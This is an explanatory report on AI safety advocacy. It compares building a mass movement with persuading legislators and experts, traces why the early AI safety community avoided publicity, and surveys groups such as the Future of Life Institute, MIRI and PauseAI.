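# Building a Popular Movement or Persuading Decision-Makers: Two Strategies for AI Safety

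## What the two strategies are and how they differ

AI safety advocates try to get governments and companies to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, but they disagree about whom to convince. Some want to build a broad movement of voters and volunteers who demand action. Others would rather focus on persuading the legislators, officials, executives and experts who make the decisions or advise on them. Some of these advocates think a mass movement would do more harm than good.

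Advocates of both strategies are worried about catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told members of the European Parliament in February 2026 that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control", according to *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, published by PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023 that wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful systems. Private citizens can't do much about this risk on their own, since a household that gives up chatbots does not slow down a laboratory. If one company stops alone, its competitors may carry on. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building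 it*, a mid-2026 essay by Da Rui and Fournes, therefore describes the race between companies as a coordination problem and asks for a treaty that binds everyone. Other advocates ask for less, such as outside audits or protection for whistleblowers, but these measures also require somebody with authority over the companies to act.

### Who the audience is, and why it acts

Mass mobilization means recruiting and organizing large numbers of ordinary people to press for a policy through votes, letters, meetings and protests. The Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page, for instance, invited people across the United States to walk out on October 20, 2026, with partners including a nurses' union and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Elite persuasion means convincing the few people who make policy decisions or directly advise on them. Typically, a policy expert brings a briefing paper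 to a legislator's office.

The strategies also differ in why the decision-maker acts. Elite persuasion works by convincing a legislator that the danger is real and that the proposed law would help. Mass mobilization gives her an incentive to act, because acting would win her votes or doing nothing would lose her some, and her private opinion of the argument matters less.

A campaign's audience does not determine whether it relies on pressure or conviction. In October 2026 the group Guardrails Action wrote to political candidates, warning of "active, mobilized opposition" to those who would not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The letter went to politicians, but its threat was about voters, and it works only if candidates believe those voters exist. A mass campaign also depends heavily on conviction, because its volunteers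 have to believe in the cause before they give up their evenings to it.

An advocate's choice between the two strategies does not always follow from whether they are an insider or an outsider. PauseAI's German chapter is clearly an outsider group, but it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Bernie Sanders is a sitting US senator who, as *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* notes, has spent part of 2026 warning the general public about existential risk.

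### Concern, salience and constituency

Politicians may have no reason to respond to a poll that finds widespread worry about AI. Concern is what people tell pollsters they worry about. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. A constituency is an organized group that politicians can see and count, and that will reward or punish them over one issue.

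The public has been concerned about AI, but the issue has not had much salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites research showing that the public broadly favors strong regulation of AI, and other research showing that the issue ranks low when respondents compare it with their other worries. A 2026 essay on American politics, *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, describes AI as widely disliked but very low in salience, and adds that a third of voters consider the economy the most important issue.

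The economy also shows that an issue can be salient without having a constituency. Ranking it first doesn't make voters a bloc that will turn on a senator over one particular tax bill. An issue can also have a constituency without being salient. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* mentions corn subsidies as a matter on which politicians cooperate while most of the public is indifferent. Growers do care, though, and politicians know which areas they live in. A movement for AI safety could in principle succeed in the same way, as a focused minority, without making AI the leading issue in an election.

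It also matters which AI issue is salient. In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht expects that as AI gets more public attention, popular opposition to it will focus on issues that already move voters, such as jobs, child safety, and dislike of big technology companies. Catastrophic risk could stay obscure even as voters rank AI higher among their concerns.

In a comment on the PauseAI essay, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia described their first meeting with a politician's staff, where a staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. The co-founder found this implausible, because surveys showed that four fifths of people were concerned about AI's negative effects. The co-founder concluded that most people who worry about AI do not write to anyone about it.

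### The legislator who agrees and does nothing

Da Rui and Fournes build their case on an imagined meeting. An expert from ControlAI, an organization that briefs politicians on AI risk, visits a member of the European Parliament. The briefing is excellent and she more or less believes it, but she does nothing. To act, she would have to use political capital, oppose an industry her own government is courting, and move before colleagues who prefer to wait. Nobody who votes for her has written to her about AI risk, and she tells herself that they surely would if it really mattered.

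The elected official is convinced, and for all she knows her voters may well be concerned too. But she lacks a constituency on the issue, and a better briefing would not give her one. Suppose instead that for six months before the same meeting she had seen steady signs that many of her constituents care and will remember at the next election. The expert's argument would be the same, but it would be politically safer for her to agree with it in public.

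The essay also describes a motive unrelated to votes, which is the safety of holding an opinion that others share. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, observed that fund managers keep their clients if they lose money along with everyone else but are ruined if they lose it alone. People who hold an unusual opinion face the same asymmetry, since being wrong does them little harm if others were wrong too. On this view, a visible movement also makes it safer for officials and senior professionals who never stand for election to take an unusual position.

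The story is based on Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament. Da Rui and Fournes report that at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026 she agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. The evidence is thin because it is one side's recollection, in an essay that asks for donations. The essay's opening summary also makes a stronger claim, that an unnamed legislator "could not act without public support". PauseAI's own report at the time quotes Bricmont as saying that momentum was gathering towards a moratorium, but doesn't mention a request for public support. Even if she made the request, she may have been describing a real constraint or politely ending the conversation.

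The same conference also produced a counterexample. Brando Benifei, one of the two legislators who steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested afterwards that the EU extend its code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development, though he had no more of a constituency behind him than Bricmont had. Perhaps a politician needs only conviction to suggest a policy, and needs voters' support only for the harder steps that follow.

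### What makes a movement count with politicians

The idea of a constituency that politicians can "see and count" draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who in *Social Movements, 1768-2004* (2004) defined a social movement as the combination of a sustained campaign that makes claims on some authority, a repertoire of actions such as marches, petitions and meetings, and public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. People show worthiness through sober behavior, neat clothes, and the presence of clergy and mothers with children. They show unity with matching banners and a common chant, numbers by filling streets and signing petitions, and commitment by turning out in bad weather or making visible sacrifices. Da Rui and Fournes use this scheme to answer the complaint that clumsy letters from amateurs persuade nobody. They reply that experts make the argument, and the letters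 only have to show how many people care and how much.

Tilly offered the four features as a description. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested them on 269 Belgian national and regional politicians. Each politician watched two invented one-minute television reports about a march for better treatment of asylum seekers. Some reports showed about 500 marchers, fewer than expected, and others showed more than 5,000. The marchers shared one message or had several, stayed calm or broke shop windows, and either planned another march or did not. The politicians then rated, from 0 to 10, how important they found the issue, how far they agreed with the marchers, and how likely they were to act. The table shows how many points each feature changed the ratings by; an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

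| Feature of the march | Importance | Agreement | Intention to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
| Unity | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
| Numbers | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

A march that did well on all four features raised politicians' average intention to act from 4.2 to 5.3. This was a real effect for a minute of television, and it was about the same on the left and the right. But how disposed politicians already were to agree mattered far more. Their predicted intention to act ranged from 2.2 for the least disposed to 9.5 for the most.

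The dispositions behind that gap were things like party, region and long-held views on asylum. A briefing doesn't change a legislator's party, so the gap doesn't show that elite persuasion works better. Wouters and Walgrave also suspect that protest has more influence on newer issues, where opinions are less settled, and AI is such an issue. However, they measured intentions, which are easier to state than to act on, and even their small march was bigger than PauseAI's largest as of mid-2026, which drew 300 people in London.

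A second experiment, with 1,003 Belgian local politicians, complicates the ranking. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests* reports that politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests, while a protest's size mainly affected what a party put on its agenda. The proposed explanation is that politicians respond to protests they expect their own voters to support. If that is right, a politician will treat a crowd as a constituency only if she thinks its members, or people like them, might vote for her.

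### The case for each strategy, and for both

People who favor public advocacy argue that the AI industry can lobby in a concentrated, well-funded way, while unorganized worry puts almost no pressure on anyone. A politician who privately shares the worry can therefore back down as soon as lobbyists pressure her. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* adds that moderation has not won the industry's consent. Leading AI companies fought California's Senate Bill 1047, a fairly light safety bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Advocates also think much of the persuading is already done. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a pause is broadly popular with Americans and that the group's job is to turn that support into action. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots advocacy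 arguably the most underfunded area in the field, given its urgency.

Leicht, by contrast, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that AI safety already has two assets, genuine public sympathy and credible experts, and that deliberately building a movement endangers both. Public sympathy has less influence on politicians once they suspect astroturfing (a funded, organized campaign that passes itself off as spontaneous), and experts get blamed for whatever the protesters do. Leicht would prefer narrow organizations that each speak for a particular group, such as young people or artists, on the AI issues that group already cares about.

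Tilly's history makes astroturfing somewhat less worrying. He found that movements have always depended on political entrepreneurs and have worked hard to look spontaneous, so being organized has not in itself stopped them from mattering. Leicht's point still holds in a narrower form, which is that getting caught astroturfing harms a movement.

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* offers a simpler argument for going to decision-makers first, which is that bureaucrats handle some grave risks, including biological weapons and asteroids, without any popular demand. Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments also agreed to a moratorium on human cloning with no strong constituency behind it, but they reply that companies and states have far stronger reasons to press on with AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strong the incentives against regulation are. If they are weak, decision-makers'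 conviction may be enough to overcome them, but if they are as strong as PauseAI thinks, some opposing pressure is needed.

Many advocates say each strategy depends on the other. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who held that lasting movements need four roles: citizens who make the concern respectable, change agents who organize them, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue onto the agenda. They see PauseAI as a change agent and leave experts and policy organizations to build elite agreement and draft a workable treaty. Transformer cites British abolitionism as a precedent because its leaders lobbied Parliament while popular support grew. That campaign took 20 years, from the founding of its committee in 1787 to the ban on the slave trade in 1807, which is a long time for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

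Doing both may not be the safe choice. Moyer's scheme, which the PauseAI essay admits is a rule of thumb, assumes that each role helps the others, but Leicht objects that one role can undermine another. The two kinds of work may also compete for the same donors, so funding a chapter organizer could leave less money for a policy team.

How to divide effort between the two strategies depends on several things that people on each side judge differently. Speed matters most to those with short timelines (estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a given level of ability), since a movement that takes ten years to build is no use if dangerous systems arrive in three. Durability is whether a policy survives the next government and the next lobbying campaign. Legitimacy is about who has the right to decide on a risk that everybody bears. Accuracy is whether the message that reaches people,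 and the policy they end up demanding, still fit the actual danger. A movement may also undergo movement drift, in which other aims that its members or allies care about more replace its founding aim. Reach across borders matters because voters in one democracy cannot bind a laboratory in another country, especially if that country's government does not answer to voters.

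## Why the early AI safety community avoided publicity

From about 2000 to 2022, the small community that worried about catastrophic AI risk directed most of its effort at researchers, philosophers and donors, and very little at the general public. Some members argued for this approach, while others had no money for a public campaign or no use for one. The distinction matters because critics of mass mobilization still use some of the old arguments, and later events have tested several of them.

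### What the early texts recommended

The most explicit advice against mass publicity came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money. Many AI safety researchers and donors came from it. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism had moved away from the mass media. Vaughan defined fidelity as how much of an idea stays intact when it passes from one person to another. It depends on how many ideas a channel can carry, how much nuance it allows, whether the setting is one where people change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust the message over time. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four counts, while a long conversation does well. The Centre therefore turned to books, podcasts, conferences and local groups.

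Vaughan had in mind the embarrassing press coverage of "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Early effective altruists had promoted the idea and worked it out in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis, but one of the resulting headlines was "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

Vaughan's post never mentions AI. The best evidence from AI safety comes from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the problem longer than almost anyone. MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that it had mostly done alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and outreach to people who might do such research. MIRI thought an international halt to AI development would be so hard to get that a technical solution looked more hopeful, and it needed mathematicians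 and engineers to find one. It doesn't attribute its approach to a fear of publicity.

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to make AI safety respectable, complained in *A Difficult Topic* (2015) that people assimilate complex new ideas "to a familiar cliché" and bring up science fiction whenever the conversation turns to machine intelligence. But he did not avoid publicity. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that his book *Superintelligence* had become a Times best-seller the year before.

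About three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned this attitude in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the idea of actively slowing AI down. She found it odd that the same people who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a benevolent superintelligence dismissed coordinating a lot of humans as unrealistic.

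### How general the norm was

Vaughan's advice was about mass media, while the taboo Grace described was about slowing AI. A person could follow one and ignore the other, and neither was a rule against telling the public that AI is dangerous.

The evidence that either attitude was widespread is fairly weak. Grace warned that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community, and that conversations in Washington, or elsewhere in Berkeley, might have gone differently. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a critique by an experienced social media campaigner, describes the model as "widely referenced within EA spaces". The model clearly had a following, then, but some people may have referred to it without acting on it.

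Lack of money also explains much of the community's avoidance of publicity. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, but that money was for grants to researchers. A research institute with $1 million a year was not going to run a national campaign, even if it wanted publicity.

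One way to tell a norm from inability is to look for people giving reasons and discouraging others. Vaughan gave reasons and changed an organization's plans because of them. Grace reports that people argued with her, and she suspected them of "wincing" at the phrase "slow down AI" while accepting milder versions under other names. So there was probably a norm against mass media at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and another against talk of slowing AI in Grace's part of Berkeley. For MIRI before 2023, indifference to the public is the simpler explanation.

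### The reasons, and how they held up

The fear of looking like cranks had some basis. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, told Bloomberg, "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at roughly the human level. Altman said people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. A tiny nonprofit warning that AGI might kill everyone could expect a worse reception than a well-connected investor who wanted to build it.

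But the ridicule may have come mainly from experts. People told Grace that it was practically impossible to convince even AI professors, let alone the rest of humanity. In her experience, though, strangers took the idea in stride. She used to raise it with Uber drivers, and a makeup artist at Sephora once ranted to her at length about the dangers of advanced AI. These are anecdotes, but in 2023 MIRI also found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected. At a Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking those present for their probability of doom. By then ChatGPT was famous and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken out, so this doesn't show that a campaign in 2010 would have been received as well.

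A related worry was that first impressions are hard to undo. Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* modeled a movement's growth by how much each person knows about its ideas and how favorably they feel towards them. Vaughan concluded that clumsy publicity makes people more aware of the ideas without making them more favorable. It may bring in recruits now but reduce the number who ever join.

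Many people first encountered the idea of AI risk in films about killer robots. If that bad first impression had done lasting harm, the public should have been hard to win over in 2023. The films may even have helped. A bad first impression of a spokesperson could still do harm, and people in the community disagree about how MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, comes across. In the comments on a collection of OpenAI's early emails, one reader thought his podcast appearances had put novices off and another replied that the YouTube comments suggested otherwise, though neither had measured the effect.

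The fear that publicity would make AI a partisan issue is much harder to find in the early texts. Grace listed ten reasons she had heard for not slowing AI, and partisanship is not among them. Vaughan came close only in remarking that politics is a very bad environment for changing minds. The worry may have developed later, once politicians were paying attention. The Senate forums of 2023 were bipartisan, but the polls taken since are better evidence of whether AI has become a partisan issue.

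The example of earning to give is good evidence for one part of the premise that ideas degrade as they spread, namely that newspapers simplify them. Whether this does harm depends on the campaign's goal. Grace pointed out that public dislike can hold back genetic engineering even if nobody understands it, and that ignorant regulation slows industries down all the time. That is a decent answer for someone who only wants AI to go slower, but a poor one for someone who wants a particular kind of audit, because a garbled demand could produce a useless law. How much mass campaigns for AI safety have garbled their message is a separate empirical question.

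Grace also addressed a reason that mainly concerned relations with the laboratories. She summarized the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that agitating for slower AI would be "defecting" against AI researchers, whose friendship helps ensure that laboratories take safety seriously. She replied that many of those researchers shared the worry about AI. In surveys, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent, so asking for caution was not obviously an attack on them.

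The safety community's friendship with the AI companies led the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to sign a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The industry fought Senate Bill 1047 a year later, which suggests that its goodwill extended to statements but not to binding rules.

### Whether talking about AI risk speeds up AI

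The most serious argument for discretion is that warnings about advanced AI lead some people to build it. Anyone who explains why advanced AI would be dangerous also has to explain why it would be powerful. Some listeners will believe that it would be powerful but discount the danger, or trust themselves to handle it better than others would. If a few of them have money and contacts, they start a laboratory, and existing laboratories then have a new competitor to stay ahead of. On this view, a larger audience is more likely to include such a person.

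MIRI itself began as an effort to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky, who founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then looked into the problem and decided he had been completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had changed its purpose.

Not everyone in the community thought faster AI was bad. In a 2015 passage quoted by Grace, Nick Beckstead, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described the claim that speeding up AI is harmful as an idea "we sometimes hear". By his simple estimate, getting advanced AI sooner could lower the total risk, because the world would spend less time exposed to other catastrophes that AI might help prevent.

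OpenAI is the hard case for elite persuasion, because its founders were just the kind of people it aims to reach. In 2015, some months before OpenAI launched, Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. He understood the argument, and his post explains that a machine need not be evil to kill everyone. It might be indifferent to people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill.

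*OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of messages released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, includes an email Altman sent Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran, with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world. Musk answered that it was "probably worth a conversation". A month later, Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

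Musk's motive was similar. He has said that OpenAI exists because he thought Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. In a 2017 email, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that they shared his worry about an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind. They also warned that OpenAI's proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

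According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Altman has credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and Yudkowsky also helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. If so, Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning against superintelligence, helped both DeepMind and OpenAI get started. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind and built OpenAI to compete with it.

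It is hard to say how much the warnings changed. Altman's credit to Yudkowsky is one remark made in hindsight. One commenter on the emails suspected that Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors, since people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. Machine learning was also advancing quickly by 2015 and would have attracted money without philosophers' warnings. The writing about AI risk most likely influenced who entered the race and how early, but it may not have determined whether there was a race.

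Even on that modest reading, the case fits the fidelity model poorly. Altman got the argument from a long book, one of the channels Vaughan recommended, and repeated it accurately. Even his premise that nobody could stop AI was common in the community. MIRI saw little hope of an international halt, and people around Grace dismissed the necessary coordination as unrealistic. MIRI concluded that researchers should work on making AI safe, while Altman concluded that somebody other than Google should build it first. Some members of the community objected after OpenAI was announced. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Alexander imagined elites who feared a nuclear monopoly and so mailed every household instructions for building a bomb. But he was criticizing OpenAI's promise to distribute AI widely, and the company already existed.

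The case also makes the worry about racers a weaker reason to prefer elites. A voter who reads *Superintelligence* and decides that somebody responsible should build AGI first can do little about it, whereas Altman could act on that idea and told Musk he thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. Technology executives are the riskiest audience per person convinced. A defender of discretion can answer that publicity also reaches executives, and that *Superintelligence* was on public sale. But after ChatGPT showed investors what AI could do, a few nonprofits could no longer have kept many of them away by staying silent.

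In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, after losing hope that technical work would succeed in time and seeing Yudkowsky's article in TIME become the magazine's most-read page for a week. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, attached a dissent to the announcement. She expected stronger technical evidence aimed at government advisers, regulators and lab leaders to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She thought research was what MIRI did best and that major regulation was unlikely within one to three years. She did not argue that publicity would draw more people into a race to build AI or make the field look foolish.

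## The advocacy organizations that formed after ChatGPT

Other people in the AI safety community changed course around the same time as MIRI. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that until about 2023 most of the community thought a worldwide pause had little chance. They prepared for a race in which the most safety-minded company gets ahead and uses its lead for safety research at the last moment. Then ChatGPT made ordinary people notice AI, and a pause began to look more achievable. Alexander thinks the community was right to put more effort into a pause, but that the shift has now gone too far. He complains that some campaigners want careful companies to stop on their own and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if the others keep racing.

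The groups that took up public campaigning ask different things of people. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI mostly publish, advertise and collect signatures. PauseAI and PauseAI US recruit members and train them to organize. Encode speaks for young people, and Stop AI tries to disrupt AI companies directly. Only PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI were founded after ChatGPT's release.

### The open letters

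The first big public appeal was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22. The institute, founded in 2014, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It also asked for longer-term measures such as a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. Anyone could sign the letter, and it received 31,810 signatures.

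The laboratories did not pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July 2023. Six months after the letter, the institute's co-founder, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the laboratories and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), the institute credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. This claim is hard to check, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter and people would have been talking about AI anyway.

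In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Hundreds of prominent AI figures signed it, according to Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk*. The statement called for no specific action, which is probably why the heads of the leading laboratories could sign it. It also differed from the pause letter because its force depended on who signed it and hardly at all on how many did.

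The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence (its website dates the text to September 22). The statement calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability, to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". In 2023 the institute had left it to laboratories and independent experts to agree on safety rules during the pause, but now it also wanted the public to have something like a veto. The institute listed 134,015 signatures in 2026, more than four times as many as the pause letter had.

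The 134,000 signatures do not amount to a constituency, because signing takes a minute and a legislator cannot easily tell which signatories live in her district or would vote on the issue. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute released in March with PauseAI, ControlAI and others, partly addresses this problem because organizations endorse it. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Politicians already know how many members a union has, although a union's endorsement does not guarantee that its members care about the issue.

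### MIRI's book and its march on Washington

MIRI wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would be enough. Its largest effort so far has been *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. According to MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, the book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and millions of people watched interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it brought in.

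The book was meant for "key decision-makers and regular people" alike, and its best-documented effects so far are on decision-makers. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026 (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026). A month later, he cited it when announcing that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable, according to MIRI's March 2026 newsletter. This suggests that a popular book can help inform policymakers, but the evidence is limited to one congressman and MIRI's own report of some conversations. MIRI conceded that it did not yet know how much of the interest would lead to action.

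MIRI has also used the book's website to recruit for a march on Washington in support of a treaty banning superintelligence. It says in *March to Stop Superintelligence* that a large march can be very powerful but a small one can send the wrong message, so it will set a date only once 100,000 people have pledged to come. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged. In August MIRI was still asking for pledges on the same condition, and by early December there was no sign that the march had taken place.

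So a campaign with an audience in the millions had found about a thousand people willing to pledge to travel to Washington. The comparison is a little unfair, because many viewers live in other countries and some sympathizers may not bother to pledge for a march that looks unlikely to happen. It still gives a rough idea of how much smaller a campaign's committed membership is than its audience.

In November 2026, MIRI returned to advertising with *Do not accept*, a film and website that present the dangers of AI as terms and conditions the public never agreed to. MIRI plans to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. On the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) welcomed the spending in *rcc's Shortform* but doubted that the film would persuade newcomers, because it doesn't define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would kill anyone.

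### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a Discord server, and a handful of people attended its first protest that May. He registered a Dutch foundation for it in February 2024. Da Rui and Fournes say they would support a better measure than a treaty-backed pause if one appeared, but that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options".

The organization grew unevenly. Individual volunteers started groups in their own countries by handing out flyers or writing to politicians, and a group could fold when one or two people got busy or moved away. The German chapter has since worked out a routine for starting groups. A full-time volunteer plans a first event with people in a new city, travels there to help publicize it, and then brings the new group into a monthly call with the others. A leadership team of about twenty, with different people at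 each meeting, set the organization's direction until December 2025, when a small paid team under Fournes took over. National chapters now run their own affairs but must accept a common charter, and the central organization can revoke their right to use the name.

PauseAI describes itself as a community of thousands with groups in more than 15 countries. It is hard to know how many of these people are active, because PauseAI had no way to count participation in its campaigns until it began using a tool for emailing representatives in 2026. But about 200 people a month apply to volunteer, around 80 came to its training conference in Brussels, and the French chapter, the first to support itself, has just over a hundred paying members. In PauseAI's first coordinated campaign, timed for an AI summit in India, twelve chapters generated thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

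About 300 people joined PauseAI's London protest in February 2026, marching from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest to date. But it organized the march with groups that mainly oppose AI's present harms, so not all 300 came to demand a pause. One marcher, who wrote *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise fairly optimistic about AI, and had mixed feelings about the event. Da Rui and Fournes say that at the assembly that closed the day, people who had come because of present harms ended up supporting a pause.

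The group's most concrete result may have come from a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which PauseAI UK got 60 policymakers to sign. TIME covered the letter and established that the company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Perhaps the letter helped, though Google may have intended to do this anyway, and da Rui and Fournes do not claim that the letter was the cause. The pressure on Google came from legislators' signatures and coverage in a national magazine, neither of which required mass participation.

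### Whether PauseAI survived its funding gap

PauseAI did all this on less than $600,000 over about three years. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists $715,000, but that is money raised by December 2025, not money spent. The two figures could well be consistent. In mid-2026 PauseAI said it had four months of funding left. At $300,000 a year, the minimum it said it needed to survive, that would be about $100,000, close to the difference of roughly $115,000. It hoped for $1 million a year, which would pay for a policy director and new chapters in Asia, or ideally $3.5 million.

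PauseAI forecast that its money would run out in October 2026. Its British chapter, PauseAI UK, was due to run out sooner. Joseph Miller, the chapter's director, wrote that it cost about £100,000 a year to run, that the global organization had paid for everything so far, and that this support would end in June. In a separate appeal, PauseAI UK said it had about three months of money left, even at minimal spending.

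The British chapter, at least, was still active after October and led a march through London on the weekend of November 21. The Turkish news agency Anadolu, in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, reported hundreds of marchers, while Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the number at around 1,000. Mills wrote for a small AI news site and gave the figure in passing, so the lower estimate is safer, but the march may well have beaten February's record. It is unclear whether the global organization found new money to keep paying its central staff, because volunteers and a separately funded chapter can hold a march without it.

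### PauseAI US and the smaller groups

PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership. It told potential donors that its founder, Holly Elmore, began as a lone organizer who quit her job, relying on a grant and individual donations of roughly $400 to $10,000. After setting up in 2024, the organization planned to spend about $300,000 a year, nearly all of it on salaries. According to its budget, the spending for the first half of 2025 was to support a protest every quarter, flyers and a social event every month, and at least two lobbying events. PauseAI US demands a treaty to pause frontier AI, but says on its donation page that it expects most of its benefit to come from making more moderate safety measures look reasonable.

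Its protests have been small. According to Transformer, Elmore's explanation is that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michael Trazzi was so frustrated after one short PauseAI protest that he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week in 2025. He told Transformer that to pressure a company, you have to come every day and be "actually annoying".

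Trazzi later founded Stop the AI Race, which asks the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to a pause if all the others credibly do the same. This condition largely avoids Alexander's objection, since no company would have to stop alone. The demand also attracted at least one person who would have stayed away from a general protest against AI. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined the group's San Francisco march on July 11 because he so admired the demand's "elegance".

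Four days before that march, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups (*Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*). He quoted Alexander's estimate that half the participants would come from the AI safety community and half from groups such as opponents of data centers. Only about two dozen people came to a weekday rally in September (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). On November 14, about 150 gathered outside OpenAI to call for a treaty between the United States and China (Skai.gr, *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI*, 2026). The London marches grew over the year, but the San Francisco ones did not clearly grow.

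Encode is closest to the narrow kind of organization that Leicht recommends. Students founded it in 2020 as Encode Justice, and it represents young people on AI policy in general. In October 2023, Encode and the Future of Life Institute wrote a letter asking for three US policies, including licensing, to address both present harms and future dangers.

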